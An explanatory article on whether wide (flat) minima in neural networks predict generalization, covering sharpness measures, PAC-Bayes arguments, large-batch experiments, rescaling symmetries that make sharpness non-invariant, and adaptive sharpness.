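# Reparametrization-invariant measures of minimum width in neural networks, and whether they predict generalization

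## What is a wide minimum, and why might it generalize better?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few mistakes on a set of training examples. It ends at or near a minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the mistakes further. A minimum is wide if the weights can move some distance from it before the network gets noticeably worse on the training examples, and narrow if a short move is enough. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at wide minima do better on examples they weren't trained on. This idea has shaped training methods and much theory, but the evidence for it is mixed and depends heavily on how one measures width.

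### Loss, minima and the generalization gap

The weights of a network that sorts images into classes can be written as one vector $w$. The loss on an image is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class, and the training loss $L(w)$ is the average loss over the $m$ training examples. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples and moves $w$ a short step in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest.

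Test error is the share of new examples, drawn from the same source as the training set, that the network gets wrong. Test loss is its average loss on those examples. The generalization gap is test loss minus training loss, the working definition in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). One can also define it as test error minus training error. A small gap does not guarantee a good network. A network with 20% training error and 21% test error has a gap of one point, but it is much worse than one with 0% training error and 5% test error. When all the networks being compared fit their training sets almost perfectly, the gap and the test error rank them in nearly the same order.

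Training loss alone does not show whether a minimum will generalize. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network of about 470,000 weights to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. With correct labels, it reached 0.1% training error and 1.8% test error. With random labels, the same architecture reached 0.7% training error, but its test error was 50.8%, no better than chance. The shape of the loss around the minimum is one property that might distinguish the two cases.

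### How to put a number on width

Flatness is another word for width, and sharpness is its opposite. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the common definitions. One of them defines the width of a minimum $w$ as the volume of the largest connected region around $w$ in which the loss stays below $L(w)+\epsilon$, for a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$.

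Another definition fixes the distance and looks at the height. For a ball of radius $\rho$ around $w$, the worst-case sharpness is

$$S_{\max}(w,\rho)=\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}L(w+u)-L(w).$$

Dinh and colleagues also divide by $1+L(w)$, which hardly matters when the training loss is close to zero. Instead of searching for the worst change $u$, one can add random Gaussian noise to every weight and average:

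$$S_{\mathrm{avg}}(w,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[L(w+u)]-L(w).$$

The remaining measures come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is the total curvature over all directions.

For small changes these definitions reduce to one another. Near $w$,

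$$L(w+u)\approx L(w)+\nabla L(w)^\top u+\tfrac12\,u^\top H u,$$

and at a minimum the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is zero, so only the quadratic term remains. Split $u$ into components $a_i$ along the eigenvectors of $H$. The quadratic term becomes $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i a_i^2$, and the ball limits $\sum_i a_i^2$ to $\rho^2$. The worst choice puts the whole budget on the largest eigenvalue, so

$$S_{\max}(w,\rho)\approx\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}.$$

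With Gaussian noise each $a_i^2$ has the same average, $\sigma^2$, and every eigenvalue counts equally:

$$S_{\mathrm{avg}}(w,\sigma)\approx\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H.$$

The average measure has a small practical advantage. Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so some gradient is usually left over. Its effect averages out under random noise, which moves the weights uphill as often as downhill. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, the leftover gradient does not cancel in the worst-case measure and can dominate it at small radii.

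"Wide" can therefore mean several different things. Suppose a loss with only two weights has two minima, A with Hessian eigenvalues 100 and 1, and B with eigenvalues 60 and 60. A is sharper by the largest eigenvalue (100 against 60), but B is sharper by the trace (120 against 101). The low-loss region is an ellipse with area $2\pi\epsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$, so A is six times as wide as B by volume. These measures can disagree in many more ways in a network with millions of weights. They also all depend on how the network is parametrized, and Dinh and colleagues proved that reparametrizing can change them drastically without changing what the network computes.

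### The argument from description length

The oldest argument for wide minima comes from information theory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in the mid-1990s in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and developed it in *Flat Minima* (1997). A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one because many of its weights can be specified roughly, while the weights at a sharp minimum need high precision. By the principle of minimum description length, under which one chooses the model with the shortest description, a flat minimum should therefore overfit less.

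Their bookkeeping goes as follows. Around $w$, draw a box whose half-width along weight $i$ is $\Delta w_i$, as large as possible while the training error stays tolerable throughout the box. The number of bits is

$$B(w)=-\sum_i\log_2\Delta w_i .$$

If a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and an error of $\tfrac14$ does no harm, two bits are enough to specify it. If the tolerance is only $\tfrac1{1024}$, it takes ten bits. Up to a constant, $B$ is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, so this argument supports measuring width by volume.

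A counting argument suggests why a short description should help. Suppose we fix the code before looking at the data. At most $2^B$ networks have a description of exactly $B$ bits. A network with true error $e$ gets all $m$ training examples right by luck with probability $(1-e)^m$, so the chance that any of these networks has an error of at least $e$ and still gets every example right is at most $2^B(1-e)^m$. When this bound is tiny, a $B$-bit network that fits the data perfectly very probably has a true error below $e$.

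For 50,000 examples and $e=0.1$, the description has to stay under about 7,600 bits, but half a million weights at two bits each take a million bits. Taken literally, then, the argument guarantees something only if nearly all the weights need almost no bits. The formal derivation by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also assumes that weights solving the real task need not be exact either, which is plausible but close to what we want to show.

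They built a training method on this idea by adding $B$ to the training error as a penalty. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27% error, ten ordinarily trained networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks trained with the penalty from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from width and how much from the smaller network.

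### The argument from PAC-Bayes bounds

Counting bits requires a code, and one has to choose the code in advance. PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the code with a probability distribution $P$ over weights, the prior, fixed before anyone sees the training data. After training one picks a second distribution $Q$, which may depend on the data. Write $L_{\mathrm{new}}$ for the expected loss on new data, and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every $Q$ satisfies

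$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\mathrm{new}}]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior.

Sharpness enters once $Q$ is the trained network plus noise. Let $Q$ be a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ centered on the trained weights $w$, and let $P$ be a Gaussian with the same spread centered on zero. The divergence is then $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, split the training term in two, which turns the bound into

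$$\mathbb{E}_u[L_{\mathrm{new}}(w+u)]\le L(w)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+u)]-L(w)}_{\text{sharpness}}+\sqrt{\frac{\overbrace{\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2}^{\text{distance from prior}}+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The sharpness term equals $S_{\mathrm{avg}}$. More noise raises it but shrinks the distance term. At a wide minimum, we can add a lot of noise without raising the sharpness term much, so we get a better guarantee.

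But sharpness never stands alone in the bound. Replace the sharpness term by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H$, ignore the logarithm, and choose the best $\sigma$. (Strictly one has to pick $\sigma$ from a list drawn up in advance, at a small cost.) The two terms then add up to

$$\frac32\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\,\operatorname{tr}H}{4m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The guarantee depends on the product of curvature and squared weight norm, so halving the Hessian trace while doubling the squared norm does not improve it. It applies to the noisy network, not the trained network.

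Dziugaite and Roy tested how good such bounds are in practice. They gave each weight its own noise level, centered the prior on the random starting weights, and adjusted $Q$ by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible. For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the guaranteed error was between 16% and 22%, while the measured test error of the noisy networks was a little over 3%. These bounds are loose, but earlier bounds for networks of this kind had exceeded 100% and so guaranteed nothing. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence from the prior was about 200,000, against 5,000 to 9,000 for the six, and the bound was useless, as it should be. So the solutions that generalized were in large regions of low error. However, the bounds did not rank the six networks well, because the network with the lowest bound tied for the highest test error before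 noise was added. Six networks are too few to conclude much from, but a quantity can appear in a valid bound and still be a poor guide to which of two networks is better.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether sharpness alone can explain generalization. They trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with either true or random labels. In part of the range, the networks trained on random labels were less sharp, the opposite of what we would expect if sharpness alone explained generalization. Plotting sharpness against distance from the prior separated the two cases correctly, because random labels required larger weights at the same sharpness. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images mixed with a varying number of mislabelled ones. All of these networks classified the 10,000 images perfectly,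 but test error rose with the number of wrong labels. Sharpness alone was again a poor guide to this error, and sharpness combined with distance from the prior did better. On handwritten digits, however, the combination could not account for the good generalization of two-layer networks with more than 128 hidden units.

Cheng and colleagues revisited the two-term view in 2026 without assuming a formula for combining the terms. They tested whether a network that is both less sharp and less complex than another also has the smaller gap. With well-chosen measures, this held for most pairs in nearly every setting they tried. The exception was a wide residual network without normalization layers, where none of their sixteen combinations worked well.

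### The large-batch experiments

Interest in flat minima revived in 2016 because networks trained with large batches, which let engineers spread training over many processors, tended to do worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches holding 10% of the training data, five times each. They measured sharpness as the largest loss increase they could find in a small box around the minimum, as a percentage of $1+L(w)$. The box was somewhat wider along large weights.

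| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
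| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the networks differed in how well they generalized. The large-batch minima were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. Around them, the loss rose steeply in perhaps 5% of the dimensions and stayed fairly flat in the rest. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the randomness of small batches moves the weights out of sharp minima. In support, they saved the weights of a small-batch run after each epoch (one pass through the data) and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Training from the early points led to sharp minima and poor accuracy, while training from later points led to flatter minima and better accuracy.

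Sharpness rose and accuracy fell in all six rows, which is impressive, but the sizes of the two changes fit less well. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network lost 3 points for a ninefold rise. Perhaps the sizes shouldn't be expected to match, since the tasks differ and MNIST leaves little room for accuracy to fall. A result in the paper's appendix is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network was no less accurate with large batches (90.3%) than with small ones (89.8%), yet its large-batch minimum was still sharp, with a sharpness of 469.

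A simpler explanation for the gap, proposed in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), is that large-batch runs make fewer weight updates in the same number of epochs. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting the number of updates can remove the gap entirely, and that with a suitable learning-rate schedule, batches of up to 8,192 images do not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Changing the batch size changes the noise, the number of steps and the distance the weights travel, so width is only one of the differences between the two columns.

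### Rank correlation, and what it leaves open

Later studies mostly train many networks with different settings and ask whether the sharper ones have the higher test error. The usual score is the Kendall rank correlation coefficient. Go through all pairs of networks. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, and $D$ the number in which it has the lower. With $M$ networks there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, and the coefficient is

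$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

Suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and test errors of 5%, 7%, 6% and 9%. In five of the six pairs, the sharper network has the higher test error. The exception is the middle two networks, so $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. A perfect match gives 1, a perfect reversal gives −1, and unrelated orderings give values around 0. With only four networks, chance alone produces 0.67 or more one time in six, which is why careful studies use dozens or thousands. $\tau$ also ignores magnitudes, so it would be the same if the last network's error were 90% instead of 9%.

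Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness correlates highly with generalization across networks, which would suggest a possible causal link. The weak one is only that the flattest networks generalize well, though some sharp ones may too.

Even a high $\tau$ does not show that flatness causes better generalization. Suppose that a higher learning rate makes minima flatter and also lowers test error by a separate route. Flatness and low error will then go together across networks trained with different learning rates, even if making a network flatter by other means would not lower test error. Testing for causation requires changing the width while holding everything else fixed. Methods that penalize sharpness during training, such as the one in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), come closer to this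 experiment, but the penalty alters the whole course of training and not just the width of the final minimum. Cheng and colleagues make a related point about weight decay, which penalizes $\|w\|^2$. It often improves test performance, yet in many networks rescaling the weights can change $\|w\|^2$ substantially without changing any prediction.

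## How can the same network be both flat and sharp?

A network with just two weights is enough to show the problem. It has one input $x$, one hidden unit with incoming weight $a$, and one output that multiplies the hidden unit's value by $b$. The hidden unit applies the rectified linear function, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Suppose the training set is a single example, the input 1 with the target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. As long as $a$ is positive,

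$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2 .$$

The loss is zero wherever $ab=1$, so the minima form a curve. Every point on the curve computes the same function, because the output depends only on the product $ab$. The Hessian at such a point is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvalue is 0, in the direction along the curve. The other is $a^2+b^2$, which is therefore both the trace and the largest eigenvalue. It is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Increasing $b$ by 0.05 raises the loss to 0.00125 when starting from the first point and to 0.125 when starting from the second, a hundred times as much.

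The curve has a flattest point, $(1,1)$, but no sharpest one. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) extends this example to longer chains of single weights, where the flattest minima are the balanced ones, with all weights equal in magnitude. Dinh and colleagues showed that full-sized ReLU networks can also be made sharper by rescaling their weights, without changing the function they compute.

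### Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network

For any $\alpha>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, and apply the map

$$T_\alpha:(W_1,W_2)\mapsto(\alpha W_1,\ \alpha^{-1}W_2).$$

Every hidden unit's output is multiplied by $\alpha$, and the second layer cancels this factor. The network's output stays the same for every input, so the training loss, test loss and test error do too. If the hidden units have biases (constants added to their inputs), they must also be multiplied by $\alpha$.

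The derivatives do change. Since $L(W_1,W_2)=L(\alpha W_1,\alpha^{-1}W_2)$ holds for all weights, we can differentiate both sides twice. This gives

$$H(\alpha W_1,\alpha^{-1}W_2)=D\,H(W_1,W_2)\,D,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of $\alpha^2$, those within the second layer grow by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and the mixed ones do not change. If $A$ and $B$ are the two layers' original contributions to the trace, the new trace is $A/\alpha^2+\alpha^2B$.

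A suitable choice of $\alpha$ can make the largest eigenvalue exceed any number $M$. At a minimum with a nonzero Hessian, at least one diagonal entry $\gamma$ is positive, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every diagonal entry. If $\gamma$ belongs to a first-layer weight, it becomes $\gamma/\alpha^2$, which exceeds $M$ when $\alpha < \sqrt{\gamma/M}$. If it belongs to a second-layer weight, a large enough $\alpha$ works instead. The trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so it also grows without limit.

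In deeper networks, looking at the whole spectrum and tolerating a few large eigenvalues does little to avoid this. One can divide all layers but one by $\beta$ and multiply the remaining layer by $\beta^{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of layers. Dinh and colleagues proved that if the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n$ weights, this rescaling can make at least $r-n$ eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

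The worst-case sharpness $S_{\max}(w,\rho)$ fails for a more direct reason. Setting $\alpha=\rho/\|W_1\|$ rescales the first layer to length $\rho$. The ball of radius $\rho$ around the rescaled weights then contains a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least that of the best constant output, however low the network's own loss is. Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches only a random subspace of the weights, and Dinh and colleagues found no such layer-rescaling construction for that version.

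### Why every minimum has infinite volume

Measuring width by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region gives $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ the same value, because both points lie in the same region, but that volume is infinite.

In the two-weight example, the region where the loss stays below $\epsilon$ is the strip $|ab-1|<\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. At a given $a$, its height in the $b$ direction is $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}/a$. The strip gets thinner as $a$ grows, but its area between $a=1$ and $a=R$ is $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\ln R$, which grows without bound as $R$ increases.

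The general proof for a network with one hidden layer uses the same stretching. It starts with a box of volume $v$ around the minimum, small enough that the loss inside it stays within the tolerance. The map $T_\alpha$ moves the box to another region with the same losses and multiplies its volume by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers differ in size, a very large or very small $\alpha$ makes the box's volume arbitrarily large. If they are the same size, every copy of the box has volume $v$, and a large enough $\alpha$ gives a copy that doesn't overlap the original. Repeating this gives infinitely many copies that don't overlap, and the intermediate rescalings connect them into one region.

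If width is measured by volume without further restrictions, all minima are equally wide (leaving aside those where a whole layer is zero), so volume cannot rank networks. The Hessian measures can rank them in almost any order.

### Moving the weights and relabelling them

Rescaling only works in networks with the right kind of activation function. Dinh and colleagues have another argument that applies to any model with continuous parameters. Describe the weights $w$ by new parameters $\eta$ through a smooth invertible map $w=g(\eta)$. The loss as a function of the new parameters is $\hat L(\eta)=L(g(\eta))$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and the chain rule gives

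$$\hat H=J^\top H J,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. Whoever chooses $g$ also chooses $J$, and with it the curvature.

One of their maps, for a single weight, is

$$\eta=\big(|w-\hat w|^2+c\big)^p\,(w-\hat w),\qquad c\ge0,\ p>-\tfrac12 .$$

For positive $c$, the reparametrization changes the curvature at $\hat w$ by the factor $c^{-2p}$. Suppose the loss has two equally curved minima, at $w=0$ and $w=1$, and set $\hat w=0$ and $c=0.01$. With $p=\tfrac12$, the curvature at the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the curvature at the second falls to a quarter of its original value, so the first is 400 times as sharp as the second. With $p=-\tfrac14$, the second is about 39 times as sharp as the first. For models with many weights, a radial map that acts only inside a ball around one chosen minimum can sharpen that minimum without changing the others.

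The literature often uses "reparametrization" for both changes of coordinates and rescaling. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish the two in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. A symmetry, such as rescaling, moves the weights from one point to another within a single parameter space, which has one loss function. A change of coordinates connects two parameter spaces, each with its own loss function, and the same network is represented by a point in each.

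In the two-weight example, a symmetry moves the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$. A change of coordinates leaves the weights at $(1,1)$ but describes them with different numbers. If we record the first weight in units of ten, $a'=a/10$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12(10a'b-1)^2$, the network's coordinates become $(0.1,\,1)$, and the Hessian trace there is 101 instead of 2.

The coordinates argument and the rescaling argument have different answers. A reasonable reply to the coordinates argument is that the coordinate maps are contrived, and that networks should be compared in the parameters engineers actually train. This doesn't answer the rescaling argument, because $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are both points in those parameters. A Riemannian metric can also make width independent of coordinates, but Kristiadi and colleagues leave invariance under symmetries to future work.

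Weight normalization, a commonly used change of parameters, replaces a weight vector $w$ by a length $s$ and a vector $v$ that sets the direction, with $w=s\,v/\|v\|$. Only the direction of $v$ matters, so multiplying $v$ by a positive number $\alpha$ leaves the network unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by $\alpha^2$. Considering only $v$ and the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian, Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum is equivalent to an arbitrarily sharp minimum and to an arbitrarily flat one.

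This is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold in any coordinates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in those bounds does not change when one transforms both the prior and the noisy network's distribution. But a round cloud of Gaussian noise usually stops being round under the transformation, so measuring sharpness with a round cloud in the new coordinates gives a different quantity. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the older arguments for flat minima fail because of this mismatch between an invariant divergence and a flatness that is not invariant.

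### Which symmetries do common networks have?

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known cases. The most important ones for sharpness are these:

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function the same | Effect on the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Multiply the layer by $\alpha>0$, divide the next layer by $\alpha$ | Eigenvalues change |
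| Single ReLU unit | Multiply its incoming weights by $\alpha>0$, divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ | Eigenvalues change |
| Weights before batch normalization | Multiply all weights into a unit by $\alpha>0$ | Curvature in those weights falls by $\alpha^2$ |
| Single tanh unit | Flip the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights | Eigenvalues stay the same |
| Hidden layer with the same activation throughout | Reorder the units | Eigenvalues stay the same |

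Units can be rescaled individually, which allows many more changes than rescaling whole layers. A layer with 1,000 ReLU units has 1,000 factors, one for each unit. The same is true of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. A measure can therefore be invariant to rescaling a whole layer by one factor and still change when one unit's incoming weights grow tenfold and its neighbor's shrink tenfold.

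*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains that odd activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) generally allow rescaling only by $1$ or $-1$. Sign flips and reorderings do not stretch the parameter space, so they cannot change the eigenvalues. The rescaling argument therefore does not apply to a plain tanh network, but the coordinates argument still does.

Normalization layers introduce a different symmetry. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a unit's input over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. If all the weights into the unit double, the mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalized input stays the same. Because no other layer has to compensate, rescaling can make the curvature in these weights arbitrarily small or large. Layer normalization instead computes these statistics across the units for each example, so it allows rescaling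 the whole layer by a common factor, but generally not rescaling different units by independent factors. Attention layers in transformers have an even larger symmetry, which involves arbitrary invertible matrices.

The problem extends beyond rescaling by positive factors. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for symmetries of the form $w\mapsto e^{\lambda A}w$, where $A$ is a fixed symmetric matrix and $\lambda$ is any real number. Unless the product of $A$ and the Hessian is zero, the Hessian trace has no upper limit as $\lambda$ varies. For layer rescaling, $A$ is diagonal, with entries of 1 for the weights of one layer and $-1$ for those of the next.

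Scaling the output layer alone is not a symmetry, though it is easy to mistake for one. A classifier usually turns its output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%. Doubling the last layer turns them into 4 and 0, and the probability rises to 98%. The predicted class and the test error stay the same, but the probabilities, the loss and the Hessian all change. (Adding the same vector to the weights of every class does leave the probabilities alone.)

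Ordinary training can have a similar effect. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 500 images of digits. It reached zero training error after 140 epochs, and they continued training it for another 1,000. The loss and sharpness kept falling, but the predicted classes did not change. Comparing the sharpness of two networks is therefore risky if one has trained for longer, even when neither has been rescaled.

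Known symmetries may not account for all the redundancy, either. Zhao and colleagues describe a ReLU unit with incoming weight 0 and bias either 0 or −1. It outputs zero in both cases, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other. So a measure that is invariant under every symmetry in the table can still, in principle, take two values for the same function.

### Does this refute the flat minima hypothesis?

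Two weight settings that compute the same function have the same test error and generalization gap, but their unadjusted sharpness can differ by any factor. This refutes one version of the claim that flatness predicts generalization, the version in which a formula can calculate test error or the generalization gap from unadjusted sharpness alone.

Rescaling weights can also change the rank correlation between sharpness and generalization. By sharpening each trained ReLU network in a set by a suitable amount, we can put the networks in any order of sharpness without changing their predictions. This can move the Kendall coefficient from 1 to −1, so whether sharpness "correlates with generalization" depends on which weight settings we compare.

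Some researchers conclude that studying the correlation is a mistake. Kristiadi and colleagues write that changes of coordinates make analyses of the correlation between Hessian-based sharpness and generalization "meaningless". *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) takes the result to cast significant doubt on whether flatness alone reliably predicts generalization. Mulayoff and Michaeli infer that sharpness is not directly related to generalization, and ask what it does affect. Miyagawa (2026) argues more cautiously, in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, that even if flatness correlates with generalization, we still don't know whether what matters is the raw geometry or the geometry that remains after the symmetries are removed.

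Others think much of the hypothesis survives. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that rescaling two layers can make any flat minimum sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum arbitrarily flat. The trace formula above supports this, since $A/\alpha^2+\alpha^2B$ is at least $2\sqrt{AB}$ for every $\alpha$, so a minimum where both layers contribute a lot of curvature stays sharp. But this lower bound exists only for some symmetries, and normalization layers remove it for the weights that feed into them. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) objects that the 2017 paper considered only the trace and the largest eigenvalue, and not how far the few large eigenvalues are separated from the rest. This is a little unfair, because the 2017 paper also covers volume, worst-case sharpness and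 large numbers of eigenvalues. Rescaling generally changes the whole spectrum, so the separation would need its own proof of invariance.

Dinh and colleagues claim less than some of the papers that cite them. They accept that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalize well tend to be flatter, but they conclude that one cannot infer good generalization from flatness "without further context".

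The main reason not to reject the hypothesis is that training doesn't reach all the equivalent copies of a network. Gradient descent with step size $s$ cannot settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds $2/s$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.1 rules out every minimum with $a^2+b^2>20$, including $(10,\,0.1)$, and leaves only those with $a$ between about 0.22 and 4.47.

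Sharpness also depends on where training starts. With very small steps, gradient descent on a ReLU network preserves the difference between the squared norms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, a result that Zhao and colleagues review. In the example, $k=a^2-b^2$ stays constant, and the trace at the end of training is $\sqrt{k^2+4}$. Networks that start almost balanced, with $k$ near 0, therefore end near the flattest copy and avoid the extreme cases. But two runs that start with different values of $|k|$ can reach the same function with different sharpness.

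The noise from small batches can also affect how sharp the trained network is. Xu and colleagues studied this in deep linear networks (networks without activation functions), using a theory of stochastic gradient descent for small learning rates. In their model, training ends at the same level of sharpness wherever it starts, although infinitely many other levels are available. That level depends partly on the noise in the training labels. It is the lowest possible if the noise is equally strong in every output, but it can be far higher if the noise is uneven.

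Zhang and colleagues applied the rescaling $T_\alpha$ with $\alpha=5.9$ at epoch 639 of the run on 500 digits, then continued training. The sharpness jumped and then quickly fell again, while the network returned to almost the same function. They describe the rescaled weights as lying in an "unnatural" region. The quick fall is good evidence that stochastic gradient descent does not stay at the artificially sharp copies, at least in one small network. But the same paper shows that the correlation between sharpness and generalization can break without rescaling. It broke in their fully connected networks when they replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, though test accuracy hardly changed.

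A newer experiment had similar results. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon, a recent optimizer that makes each layer's update approximately orthogonal. With a fixed learning rate and 64 runs per optimizer, the largest Hessian eigenvalue correlated with the generalization gap within each optimizer's runs. The Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, ranged from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for stochastic gradient descent. When the learning rate decayed during training, which gave more accurate networks with all three optimizers, they found no such correlation.

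The eigenvalue differed a great deal between optimizers without a matching difference in the gap. The optimizers may tend to settle at differently scaled copies of similar functions, or the functions may differ and flatness may have little to do with how well they generalize. Unadjusted sharpness changes in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. That requires a measure that gives $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ the same value.

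## Can sharpness be measured relative to the size of the weights?

One way to treat $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ alike is to change the weights by percentages instead of fixed amounts. Adding 0.05 to $b$ raised the loss a hundred times as much at the second point as at the first. Increasing $b$ by 5% makes $ab$ equal to 1.05 at both points, so the loss rises to 0.00125 in each case.

In 2016, Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness partly relative to the size of the weights. Their box let each weight move by an amount proportional to $|w_i|+1$. The added 1 gives weights near zero some room to move, but it breaks the invariance. If we multiply each diagonal entry of the Hessian by $(|w_i|+1)^2$, the trace is 8 at the first point and 122 at the second. The ratio is 15, compared with 50 for the ordinary trace.

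### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, removed the constant from the definition. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest loss increase when the size of each weight limits how far it can move:

$$S_{\max}^{\rm ad}(w,\rho)=\max_{\|u/|w|\,\|_p\le\rho}L(w+u)-L(w).$$

The division is entry by entry, so $u/|w|$ lists the relative change in each weight. With $p=\infty$, every weight may change by up to a fraction $\rho$ of its size. With $p=2$, the squared relative changes must sum to at most $\rho^2$. Andriushchenko and colleagues also use an average version, in which weight $i$ receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$.

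A substitution proves the invariance. Let $\kappa$ be a list of positive factors, one per weight, that leaves the network's function unchanged whatever the weights are. For layer rescaling, the factors are $\alpha$ in one layer, $1/\alpha$ in the next and 1 elsewhere. At the rescaled weights $\kappa\odot w$ (where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry), write every permitted change as $u=\kappa\odot u'$. The factors cancel in the constraint, which becomes $\|u'/|w|\,\|_p\le\rho$. The loss becomes

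$$L(\kappa\odot w+\kappa\odot u')=L(\kappa\odot(w+u'))=L(w+u').$$

So the same losses are within reach from both copies, and the maximum is the same. The average version works the same way.

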